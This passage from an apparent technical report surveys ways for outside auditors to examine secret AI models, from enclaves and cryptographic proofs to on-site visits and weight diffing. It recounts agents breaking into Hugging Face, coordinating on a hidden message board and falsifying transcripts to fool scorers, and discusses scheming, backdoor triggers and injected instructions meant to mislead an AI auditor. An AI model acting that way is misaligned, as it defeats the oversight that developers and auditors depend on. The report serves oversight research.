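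The design aims to detect suppressed abilities and leftover hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't include fine-tuning, which was the best method for finding both in the experiments described earlier. A developer could add a training function like Tinker's to the menu and keep the resulting weights inside the enclave.

Enclaves can run training. Tinfoil (2026) describes a customer, Workshop Labs, that is building a service to fine-tune open models in them. In that service, the training data is secret and the original weights are public, so the main danger is a leak of the customers' data. In an audit of a closed model, the weights are secret, so the developer would have to review the auditor's training code or strictly limit how much output can leave the enclave. A limit small enough to protect the weights would still allow a few pages of results, so it could replace much of the review, but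 the code could still reveal smaller secrets, such as the model's layout.

### An AI auditor that releases only a verdict

Another proposal is to put an AI auditor inside the enclave with the model being audited. Both sides would agree on which model to use as the auditor, its instructions and the form of its answer. The auditor could read any activations, investigate unexpected results and write new tests, but the enclave would release only its verdict. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the general case for using language models this way between parties that do not trust each other.

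Ordinary code at the exit can limit each answer to yes or no, whatever the AI auditor tries to send. This protects the weights very effectively, because a thousand such answers carry only 125 bytes. The answers could still reveal small secrets. Thirteen well-chosen ones are enough to identify a model's hidden width if it is no more than 8,192, and McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that developers may regard even the size of the weights as highly sensitive.

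Longer answers are much riskier. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) ran three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in an enclave and gave them documents containing sensitive details. In a question-answering task, attackers' queries made the undefended models repeat those details in 57 to 100 percent of their answers. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such queries and added a second model to check answers and rewrite any that leaked. This cut the rate to about 1 percent for exact repetition and 1 to 3 percent when they also counted paraphrases. Checking an answer raised the response time from 2 or 3 seconds to about 11 seconds, and rewriting one raised it to about 40 seconds.

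A short verdict avoids most of that leakage but may hide the reasons to doubt it. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that answers yes-or-no questions about private code. In one case, Google's Gemini CLI answered yes to a question about a project called ALPS. Someone who received only that answer would not have seen the auditor's written summary, which noted that important patches were missing and that the project had no dedicated test folder, contrary to the project's claims.

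Current evidence also gives little reason to trust an AI auditor's clean verdict on a model's hidden behaviour. With the best set of tools in AuditBench, an AI agent found the planted behaviour 58 percent of the time. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and the AI auditor catches 58 percent of those models and never raises a false alarm. A clean verdict would then lower the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour only from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. A stronger AI auditor would do better, but before trusting its verdicts, people would have to measure its error rate on models with planted behaviours, including kinds it had not seen before.

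Attestation can prove which AI auditor ran, but not that it examined the right material. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that the data would be too easy to tamper with, and suggested connecting the enclave to the data centre so it could make many queries of its own. That would make a staged set of logs harder to maintain, but would also give the AI auditor access to far more of the developer's systems.

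The material could also contain instructions designed to mislead the AI auditor, and the model under test might include similar instructions in its replies. If the auditor is an open model, both sides can inspect it, but the developer can also test attacks on a private copy until one works. Using a closed model makes this harder, but involves another company with its own secrets, possibly a competitor of the developer.

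The human auditor would have to sign off on a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. It might be better to let the AI auditor write a report of a few kilobytes and have the developer redact trade secrets before its release, as long as the human auditor can see how much was removed. A report of that size can describe a failed test in enough detail for someone to repeat it, but is too small to hold a useful share of the weights.

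## Cryptographic schemes: proofs and encrypted computation

An enclave protects an audit only if the chip's maker and the machine's host are trustworthy. Cryptography can remove the need for that trust. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince anyone that its secret weights achieved a certain benchmark score, without revealing anything else about the weights' values. Homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation can also hide the auditor's prompts. These methods all need far more computation than an enclave.

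### A benchmark score proved in five steps

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proved benchmark results for small models with hidden weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZkAudit, which can also prove that the developer trained a model's hidden weights on a particular hidden dataset. The toy network from the start of this report, with weights of 0.5, 3 and 1, can illustrate the procedure.

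1. **Commit to the weights.** The developer publishes a commitment, such as a hash of the weights combined with a secret random number. Nobody can work out the weights from it, and the developer cannot change them later without changing the hash.
2. **Write the test as a circuit.** A circuit is a list of equations over whole numbers. If the network stores its hidden weight and activation in tenths, the 0.5 becomes 5. For an input x, the equations are h = w₁x, yes = w₂h and no = w₃h. To show that "yes" won, the circuit also requires yes − no to appear in a table of positive numbers.
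3. **Run it.** For an input of 2, the developer fills in h = 10, yes = 30 and no = 10.
4. **Produce the proof.** The developer's software encodes all the values as polynomials, mixes in random numbers to hide them, and shows that the equations hold at a randomly chosen point.
5. **Check it.** The auditor compares the proof with the commitment, the public question and the claimed answer. With ZkAudit, this takes about 10 milliseconds.

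One random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and there are 2¹²⁴ possible points, a false calculation has less than one chance in 10³¹ of passing.

To prove a benchmark score, South and colleagues repeat this for each question and bundle the proofs, which all refer to the same hash of the weights. The bundle reveals every answer. A further circuit can add up the correct answers and release only the total, but proving it takes more computation. Both systems reveal the model's general architecture.

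ZkAudit's costs depended heavily on the question. One audit checked whether a film recommender ranked an item unfairly low. Estimating the item's rank to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while estimating it to within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. Another audit compared the recommender with a version trained under different conditions. It cost $8,456 because the developer had to prove the training twice.

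### Why neural networks are awkward to prove

Language models normally use floating-point numbers, and the results can change slightly with the software or the order of additions. A proof needs exact equations, so the developer first has to convert the model into a version that uses only whole numbers, and the proof applies to that version.

Rounding can ruin the conversion, as an example from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues shows. Suppose softmax has to turn 0.5 and 1 into probabilities of one-third and two-thirds. Stored in thousandths, the numbers are 500 and 1,000, which add up to 1,500. Dividing each by the sum and rounding gives 0 and 1. The circuit has to multiply each number by 1,000 before dividing to get the correct 333 and 667 thousandths.

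The arithmetic also wraps around at a large prime. If the prime were 7, then 3 × 3 would equal 2, and a dishonest developer could claim 2 as the answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2³¹, and a single step of an ordinary model can produce sums as large as 2²⁹. The circuit therefore has to include limits that keep every value below the prime.

Functions such as softmax are slow to prove because the circuit has to look up their values in tables. Softmax took 56 to 64 percent of the proving time in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about training, for models with one to two billion parameters.

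Training is harder still because each update multiplies a gradient by a small number such as 0.01, so coarse rounding can erase the update. With ZkAudit, proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 seconds at the lowest precision tested and 328 seconds with three more bits, nearly doubling with each extra bit.

### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

In 2024, South and colleagues used the software EZKL to prove a single prediction by a language model with 250,000 parameters. The proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes), and the developer's proving key, a file used to make the proofs, was 219 gigabytes. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that EZKL ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine when a model's width reached 512.

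Several later systems are much faster. The GPT-2 figures below come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). The Llama-3 figure comes from a 2025 preprint that, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, did not describe its experimental setup. The Qwen figure is for Solberg's Sable. The last row is for FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic announced in November 2026 in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, with Solberg's summary of its performance.

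| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Proving time | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 32 processor threads | 526 s for 16 tokens | 33 |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 1 processor core | 150 s per token | 150 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 1 RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, 16 billion used per token | 1 H100 GPU | 111 tokens per second | 0.009 |

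Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. FlashProve hides the weights, so it is more relevant for auditing proprietary models. Its commitment also has a usage limit, but that limit is 688,127 batches. At 24 windows of 1,024 tokens per batch, that is about 17 billion tokens, more than most audits would need.

Cost is not the main obstacle. FlashProve proves a 1,024-token window in about 9 seconds, which costs less than a cent at $3 per GPU-hour. A benchmark of 10,000 multiple-choice questions, with one window each, would take about 26 GPU-hours and cost $77. FlashProve suits such a benchmark because its standard proof checks one token, the model's top choice after the given text.

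FlashProve's tests came within a factor of 2.5 of the model size of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. The gap in text length is larger, because the tests used 1,024 tokens and an agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands. Attention compares each token with the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four separate 4,096-token texts but 398 seconds to prove one 16,384-token text. Attention was about half the work at that length, so a text ten times longer would need roughly 5.5 times as much computation per token.

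Proving is also much slower than running a model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times, whereas GPU enclaves usually add 5 to 7 percent for ordinary serving. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks that must rely on cryptography alone, and enclaves where people are willing to trust hardware.

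### Hiding the auditor's prompts

A zero-knowledge proof hides the developer's secrets but not the auditor's. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the developer sees the whole test in both 2024 systems. If the developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the questions, it cannot train those weights to pass. But it can still train its next model on the questions, so the auditor can use them only once.

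Homomorphic encryption lets the developer process a prompt without reading it. The auditor encrypts the prompt, the developer runs the model on the encrypted prompt, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. The weights stay on the developer's machines.

In a toy scheme, the auditor's secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the auditor adds a random multiple of 10, called noise, and a random multiple of 1,001. For example, 2 might become 2 + 10 + 3,003 = 3,015, and 3 might become 3 + 20 + 5,005 = 5,028. To decrypt, the auditor takes the remainder after dividing by 1,001, then keeps its last digit. The developer can add the encrypted numbers to get 8,043, which decrypts to 5, or multiply them to get 15,159,420, which decrypts to 6.

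If the developer multiplies by 5,028 again, the noise grows larger than the key, and the result decrypts to 2 instead of 8, the last digit of 6 × 3 = 18. Real schemes use much larger numbers and periodically refresh the encrypted values to reduce the noise, which takes a lot of computation. They also have to approximate functions such as softmax with additions and multiplications. Some systems avoid this approximation by having the auditor decrypt the activations, apply the function and encrypt the results again, but the activations can reveal the weights.

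Secure multiparty computation hides numbers by splitting them. The developer and auditor each hold a random-looking share of every number, and the shares add up to the true value. They can add numbers without communicating, but have to exchange messages to multiply them. To multiply the auditor's x = 2 by the developer's w = 3, they use shares of two random numbers, a = 5 and b = 4, and of their product, 20. They reveal only x − a = −3 and w − b = −1, then calculate

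xw = ab + (x − a)b + (w − b)a + (x − a)(w − b) = 20 − 12 − 5 + 3 = 6

The developer can't work out x because it doesn't know a, and the auditor can't work out w because it doesn't know b. The answer stays split between them until both choose to combine their shares.

These exchanges require a lot of data and add delay. In a model 7,168 numbers wide, each party has to send about 57 kilobytes per token for one matrix multiplication, at eight bytes a number. With 60 layers and four such multiplications per layer, that is about 14 megabytes per token in each direction, or 7 gigabytes for a 500-token reply. Softmax and other non-linear functions require more data. If each layer needed 50 exchanges and each exchange took 10 milliseconds, one token would take 30 seconds even with unlimited bandwidth.

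Researchers have applied both methods to language models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) says their overhead is significant and that much of multiparty computation's overhead comes from communication. Protecting against parties that break the rules adds even more. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that training an eight-layer image model this way could require 5 petabytes of traffic and $450,000 in network fees.

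Neither method on its own proves that the developer used the right model. With homomorphic encryption, the developer cannot read the auditor's prompts but could still run them on a safer model without the auditor knowing. A fully private and verified audit would have to combine encrypted computation with proofs and incur the overhead of both.

### Seven audit methods as circuits

A circuit can express any of the methods in this report, so all of them are possible in principle. The table compares what each would add to a proof of ordinary text generation.

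| Method | Additional work to prove | Closest demonstration | Main cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | random choice of each token | replies from Qwen2.5-32B | long replies |
| Reading scores | almost none | forward passes of Llama 4 Maverick | precision and leakage |
| Fixed probe | one weighted sum per token | the same forward passes | the forward pass |
| Steering | one vector addition per token and layer | the same forward passes | activations outside the expected range |
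| Gradients | a backward pass | small image models and recommenders | precise arithmetic |
| SAE training | training on up to a billion tokens or more | training of small image models | the training loop |
| Fine-tuning | training and a new commitment | small image models, and parts of training for language models up to 13 billion parameters | the training loop |

Proofs of **sampling** need a random seed that the developer did not choose. Otherwise, the developer could rerun a prompt until the model behaved well and prove only that reply. Sable takes part of its seed from the person who sends the prompt, and proves that the model drew each token correctly. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a shortened reply still passes its check. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving the 300,000 replies needed to look for a one-in-100,000 behaviour would cost about $2,300.

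The circuit already computes **next-token scores**, but measuring the probability of rare answers requires high numerical precision. If the circuit stores probabilities in thousandths, a probability of one in 100,000 rounds to zero. The developer could release logits and let the auditor compute the probabilities, though enough logits would reveal the model's last layer.

A **fixed probe** adds only 7,168 multiplications per token, compared with about 16 billion for Llama 4 Maverick. The auditor first has to obtain activations to train the probe, and the probe may work less well on the whole-number version of the model. **Steering** also adds little computation, but a strong vector could push activations beyond the limits built into the circuit. The developer would then have to redesign those limits before anyone could rely on the proof.

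Proving **gradients** requires a circuit that includes the backward pass, which resembles the forward pass but needs finer precision. ZkAudit proves this step for small models. A gradient-guided prompt search takes thousands of passes, so proving all of it would take far more computation than proving one reply.

**SAE training** requires a very large number of forward passes and a training loop. At FlashProve's speed, proving the forward passes for a billion tokens would take about 2,500 GPU-hours and cost $7,500, not including any proof of the SAE's own training. The developer could avoid most of this work by proving only that the finished SAE reconstructs activations accurately on an agreed sample. But that would not show that the training text included the right subjects, which mattered in the hidden-goal experiments.

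Proofs of **fine-tuning** for language models have begun to appear. On models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, *zkLLMPoT* took 16 to 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers for 512 tokens. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. After full fine-tuning, the developer would have to commit to all the weights again, but with LoRA it could keep the original commitment and add one for the much smaller adapter.

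### Confirming a result and searching for one

Proofs work well when both sides have agreed on a test, but they are much less convenient when an auditor is exploring. A new prompt can use the same circuit, but a new measurement, such as a probe at a different layer, needs a new circuit. Somebody has to write the new circuit, check its limits and make sure its output does not reveal too much.

South and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which they call "predict, then prove". The developer returns a result immediately and produces the proof later. An auditor could explore the model at normal speed and ask for proofs only of the important findings.

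Proofs of individual model outputs work better for confirming failures than for confirming clean results. If a gradient-guided search finds a prompt that produces dangerous instructions, one proof of the model's reply is enough, regardless of how the search was run. If the developer reports that the search found nothing, the auditor needs proof that the developer ran the whole search. Similarly, proving that a fine-tuned model can do something dangerous requires only the final weights and one test. But a developer that wanted a reassuring result could deliberately train the model badly, and an auditor would need a proof of the training itself to rule that out.

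### The committed model and the deployed model

As with an enclave, a developer could prove results for one set of weights and sell access to another. To prevent this, South and colleagues let customers challenge past replies. The developer must then prove that weights with the same hash as the tested ones could have produced the reply.

A small number of random challenges can catch frequent model substitution. If the developer uses a different model for 1 percent of requests, 300 random challenges have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those requests. This works only if the developer doesn't know in advance which replies will be challenged.

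Converting the model to whole numbers makes honest developers fail the check too. In tests of FlashProve, the converted model's most likely next token differed from the ordinary 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. At the lower rate, if the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match exactly less than 0.1 percent of the time. A developer would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers or accept a looser check. The mismatch was 13.7 percent for Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, though its versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

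Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the conversion. The developer commits to the weights it actually deploys, along with their number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. Software records the model's ordinary calculations, and the developer later proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within normal rounding error. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k checks all miss it with probability

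(1 − σ)^k

For σ = 0.5 and k = 105, the probability that the random checks miss the bad parts is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. It has to be that small because a dishonest developer could retry the proof, perhaps 2⁶⁴ times, until the checks missed them.

Under the default threshold of one half, a developer could cheat on 49 percent of the computation in every reply and still pass, although Song notes that the developer would have to keep both models loaded and would save at most half the cost. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, even with fewer checks than the strictest setting, so the system is far from ready for the largest models.

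*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a spot check that takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. For Llama-2-7B, committing to a record of the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas proving it with zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system, took 388 seconds. But each spot check reveals the activations and weights it checks, in a proof of about 3.4 megabytes, so a developer with secret weights could not allow many of them.

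Even a perfect proof about the deployed weights would not cover other parts of the product. Song's system does not yet cover log-probabilities or separate models that filter messages, so it could not have confirmed the final GPT-5.5 safeguards for UK AISI.

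## On-site access at a developer's premises

A developer can invite auditors to its offices to work on its own machines, instead of having them work on a secret model remotely using enclaves or cryptographic proofs. The best-documented example came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

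### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI gave the investigators transcripts of the agents' work, including their raw chains of thought, and a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had used to coordinate. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits.

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It then invited the investigators back twice.

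| Visit | Transcripts available | Token limit per minute | Share of relevant agent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, later 285 | 40 million | not yet measured |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | 180 million | about 30% |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | 400 million | just over 90% |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those to an agent. OpenAI later traced three more. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the board. With this larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them.

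The fuller data changed the findings by revealing, on the third visit, that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts while testing ways to fool the scoring software. An audit that ended after the planned two days would probably have missed this.

### No access to the main model

The investigators could draw detailed conclusions from the transcripts about what the agents did and how they reasoned. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, some after noting that it was outside their assigned task. But the investigators could not prompt the model that ran about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either.

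The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators used that model as an assistant to search and classify the transcripts. METR's list of what OpenAI provided contains only text records and API credits, with no activations, gradients or weights.

The two sides had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. An auditor would need training data and earlier versions of the model to study how the behaviour arose, and would want to rerun the model in altered situations to study whether it could have been worse.

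The public explanation of how the behaviour arose therefore comes only from OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and were then reinforced by training. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together. METR did not see this account before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope.

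"On-site access" describes a place and a set of permissions, and does not imply any particular operation on the model. The investigators had less access to the main model than an ordinary API customer has to a released one. METR had more access earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and see raw chains of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* treats on-site work as a physical safeguard, just as a confidentiality agreement is a legal one, which seems right.

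No published audit appears to describe outsiders reading activations, computing gradients or fine-tuning a proprietary model on a developer's premises. The on-site environment that OpenAI announced for Goodfire and three other organisations could produce the first such audit.

### What an isolated machine could permit

An on-site machine could technically support every operation from sampling text to reading weights. The developer would load a copy of the model onto computers with no outside connection, and the auditor would bring code and test data. A supervisor would check anything the auditor wanted to take away.

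On-site access suits auditors who need to write their own code. If no program can send data out of the room, the developer can concentrate on reviewing the results that auditors take out. An auditor who found something odd could write a new test the same day, including one that a fixed menu of tests does not offer.

On-site access also makes it practical to move large volumes of data. A 100-gigabit-per-second link inside a data centre could transfer the 14.3 terabytes of activations from the earlier SAE example in 19 minutes, and none of the data would have to leave the building.

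Auditors could also fine-tune a copy of the model on unfiltered data, though hardware would be the main constraint. A common training setup keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each weight, so full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model takes 16 terabytes, or about 114 H200 GPUs before counting activations. At $3 per GPU-hour, those GPUs would cost about $8,200 a day. LoRA needs much less memory because only the small adapter requires the full 16 bytes per weight. One or two machines with eight GPUs each could hold the rest of the model.

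The developer would still control the machines, so the auditor would need some evidence that the model running on them was the one under audit. Attestation could help with that on site too.

### Time, computing capacity and the exit

Time was the most obvious limit on METR's work. The investigators searched the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, but for three of them, including evasion of security checks, they did not have time to read much of the analysis from the final search. By comparison, METR says one of its employees and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

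Computing capacity limited how much the investigators could do in that time. Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long. If the average was 5 million, the full set held 6.5 billion tokens. Running all 12 searches would then take more than 32 hours at the first visit's token limit, but just over 3 hours at the last visit's.

The investigators also had to rely on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do most of the reading. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators, since copies of it had taken part in the attack. An auditor could reduce this risk by bringing an open-weight model to run on the isolated machine, if the developer allowed it.

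On-site work also takes up the developer's staff time. Nine researchers answered METR's questions while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way. Charnock and colleagues count this strain among the drawbacks of deeper access and suggest measures such as appointing a liaison. Staff who supervise an auditor also learn what the tests are, just as they would by reviewing the auditor's code. Hurel and colleagues recommend access that expires after a set time and covers only what the task requires. These limits protect the developer, but if they are too tight, the auditor cannot follow an unexpected lead.

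The last limit is on what the auditor may take away or publish. METR could always describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

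The investigators also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor who depends on future invitations is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to enter.

### Training data, checkpoints and records of decisions

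Auditors may need information that no computation on the finished weights can supply. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (5 July 2026) proposes that outsiders examine how a developer trained a model as well as the resulting model. Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A scheming model could pass every final test if it acted on those goals only when it was unlikely to be caught and its reasoning had become too hard to interpret. The tendency might have been easier to see earlier in training.

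Suppose a model reasons about deceiving its trainers in 5 percent of replies halfway through training, and later training reduces the visible rate to 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 replies from the halfway point would contain about 50 cases. A sample of the same size from the finished model would have about a 90 percent chance of containing none. An auditor who saw both samples would know to investigate whether training had removed the tendency or only its visible signs, but could not tell which from the final sample.

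Apollo divides the work into three tiers.

**Checkpoint evaluations** test versions of the model saved during training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for the auditor, or give the auditor API access to the checkpoints. Apollo prefers API access because the auditor can then adapt each test to the previous result. Both options require raw chains of thought, which a competitor could use in bulk to train an imitation of the model.

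Data inspections cover the examples, training tasks, reward models and model attempts used in training. They can reveal whether training rewarded deceptive behaviour, which a separate test cannot establish. They can also help trace the cause of such behaviour. A slight pressure towards cheating across hundreds of training tasks is much harder to remove than a single faulty dataset, which is fairly easy to replace.

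**Process reviews** examine the developer's decisions. When a warning sign appears, a developer might fix the faulty task and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or add training data that makes the bad behaviour disappear. Each fix may be reasonable, but many fixes together can select for a model that merely passes the checks. If each had a 10 percent chance of hiding a problem without solving it, ten independent fixes would have a 65 percent chance of hiding at least one. The final weights contain no record of how many fixes the developer made.

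Apollo suggests starting with limited data inspections. An auditor could study only the data used between two nearby checkpoints that behave very differently, or an old training run whose secrets have lost much of their value. The developer could also run the auditor's grading instructions on the data and return only scores and a few examples.

To protect bulk data, Apollo recommends using machines that the developer controls and limiting how fast data can leave them. These measures do little to protect secrets short enough for an auditor to remember, such as a model's architecture or a training trick, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements for those.

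Apollo Research, which plans to offer these assessments itself, says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet seen a clear case of scheming emerge that could be used to test the method. Researchers could test the idea by planting a tendency early in a training run, suppressing it later, and seeing whether auditors with checkpoints find it more often than auditors with only the final model.

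An auditor could do much of this work remotely if the developer offered checkpoints through an API and sent a redacted log of its decisions. But an auditor on site can question the people who made those decisions and ask for more when the records look incomplete, as METR did.

### The EU's power to demand access

All the access described so far was voluntary, but Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require it. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission can use this power when a developer's answers to earlier information requests are insufficient, or when its scientific panel issues an alert about systemic risk. Developers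 that refuse access face fines.

The article does not mention weights, activations or visits. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, a draft of the detailed rules allowed the European Commission to request model weights, internal access and the infrastructure hosting the model, among other things. The draft also required each request to specify the technical means and conditions of access, which would avoid the ambiguity of a phrase like "on-site access". The Commission has since adopted rules for these evaluations as Implementing Regulation 2026/1755.

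The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. Its AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their agents hacked outside organisations. The office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, summarising a Euronews report). Its questions cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

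## Audits done with the weights in hand

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outside auditors can do almost anything to the finished model that an insider could. Audits of these open-weight models therefore show which methods auditors use when access is unlimited, and which of those methods require a copy of the weights.

### What CAISI did with GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed it the following month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own cloud servers and gave it these tests.

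| Subject | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack skills | exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's code; hacking puzzles | 21% and 39% |
| Software | translating programs between languages; fixing real bugs | 42% and 75% |
| Science and mathematics | five benchmarks | 75–99% |
| Hijacking of agents | 31 public attacks; an automated search for new ones | no public attack worked; the search took longer than on other open models |
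| Safeguards | malicious cyber requests; sensitive biology questions; 10 exploit tasks | refused most cyber requests but none of the exploit tasks |

CAISI describes no test of GLM-5.2 that read activations, computed gradients or changed weights. It sent the model inputs and graded the outputs, as it did with closed American models through their APIs, so it could have done the same audit through a text endpoint.

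Having the weights still helped CAISI, because self-hosting kept the prompts from several private benchmarks away from Z.ai and let CAISI know which version it was testing. It chose the 8-bit version, which Z.ai seems to serve to users, and checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. An attested enclave could provide similar privacy and evidence about the version.

UK AISI and CAISI had less convenient access to the model they tested for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published two weeks later on 23 July. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes say they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from one benchmark, so the estimate was less precise than for other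 models.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in refusals intact. Anyone who hosts the model can remove those refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) later warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. Auditors with the weights have several ways to look for such differences.

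### Comparing two versions of a model

Model diffing looks for what changed between two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens it to the way programmers review changes to software without rereading all the code. The most direct form subtracts the old weights from the new ones:

ΔW = W_new − W_old

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) broke this difference into directions and ranked them by strength. Suppose fine-tuning changes a 2 × 2 matrix so that each unit of the second input adds 3 more to the first output and 4 more to the second than it did before. The whole change then lies along one direction, (0.6, 0.8), with a strength of 5.

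The researchers kept the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer, then looked for prompts whose activations lined up with a direction much more or less than in ordinary conversations. On models with planted backdoors, the method caught 93 to 100 percent of uses of the secret trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. On three models trained to forget certain topics, it caught 36 to 95 percent of questions about those topics. The directions also revealed what companies had emphasised in training commercial models, including emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

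The program has to read both sets of weights, but its output is much smaller than either. For a model with 60 layers and a width of 7,168, all the directions take up 34 megabytes. The method needs the earlier version, which a public release may not include. When Zhong and Raghunathan used only the final weights, detection ranged from perfect on some models to almost random on others. An auditor working at the developer's office, where the earlier versions are, might learn more than one who downloads the finished model.

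Some model comparisons need only text. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model describe the differences between two models. This approach did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders and usually found more abstract differences.

### Searching for a planted backdoor

A backdoor makes a model misbehave when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that black-box tests often miss, because an auditor is unlikely to guess the trigger.

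Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the suspect model.

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the changes in the early layers act on it. Call this score s.
3. Do the same for about five harmless fine-tuned versions of the base model, and find the average μ and standard deviation σ of each token's scores.
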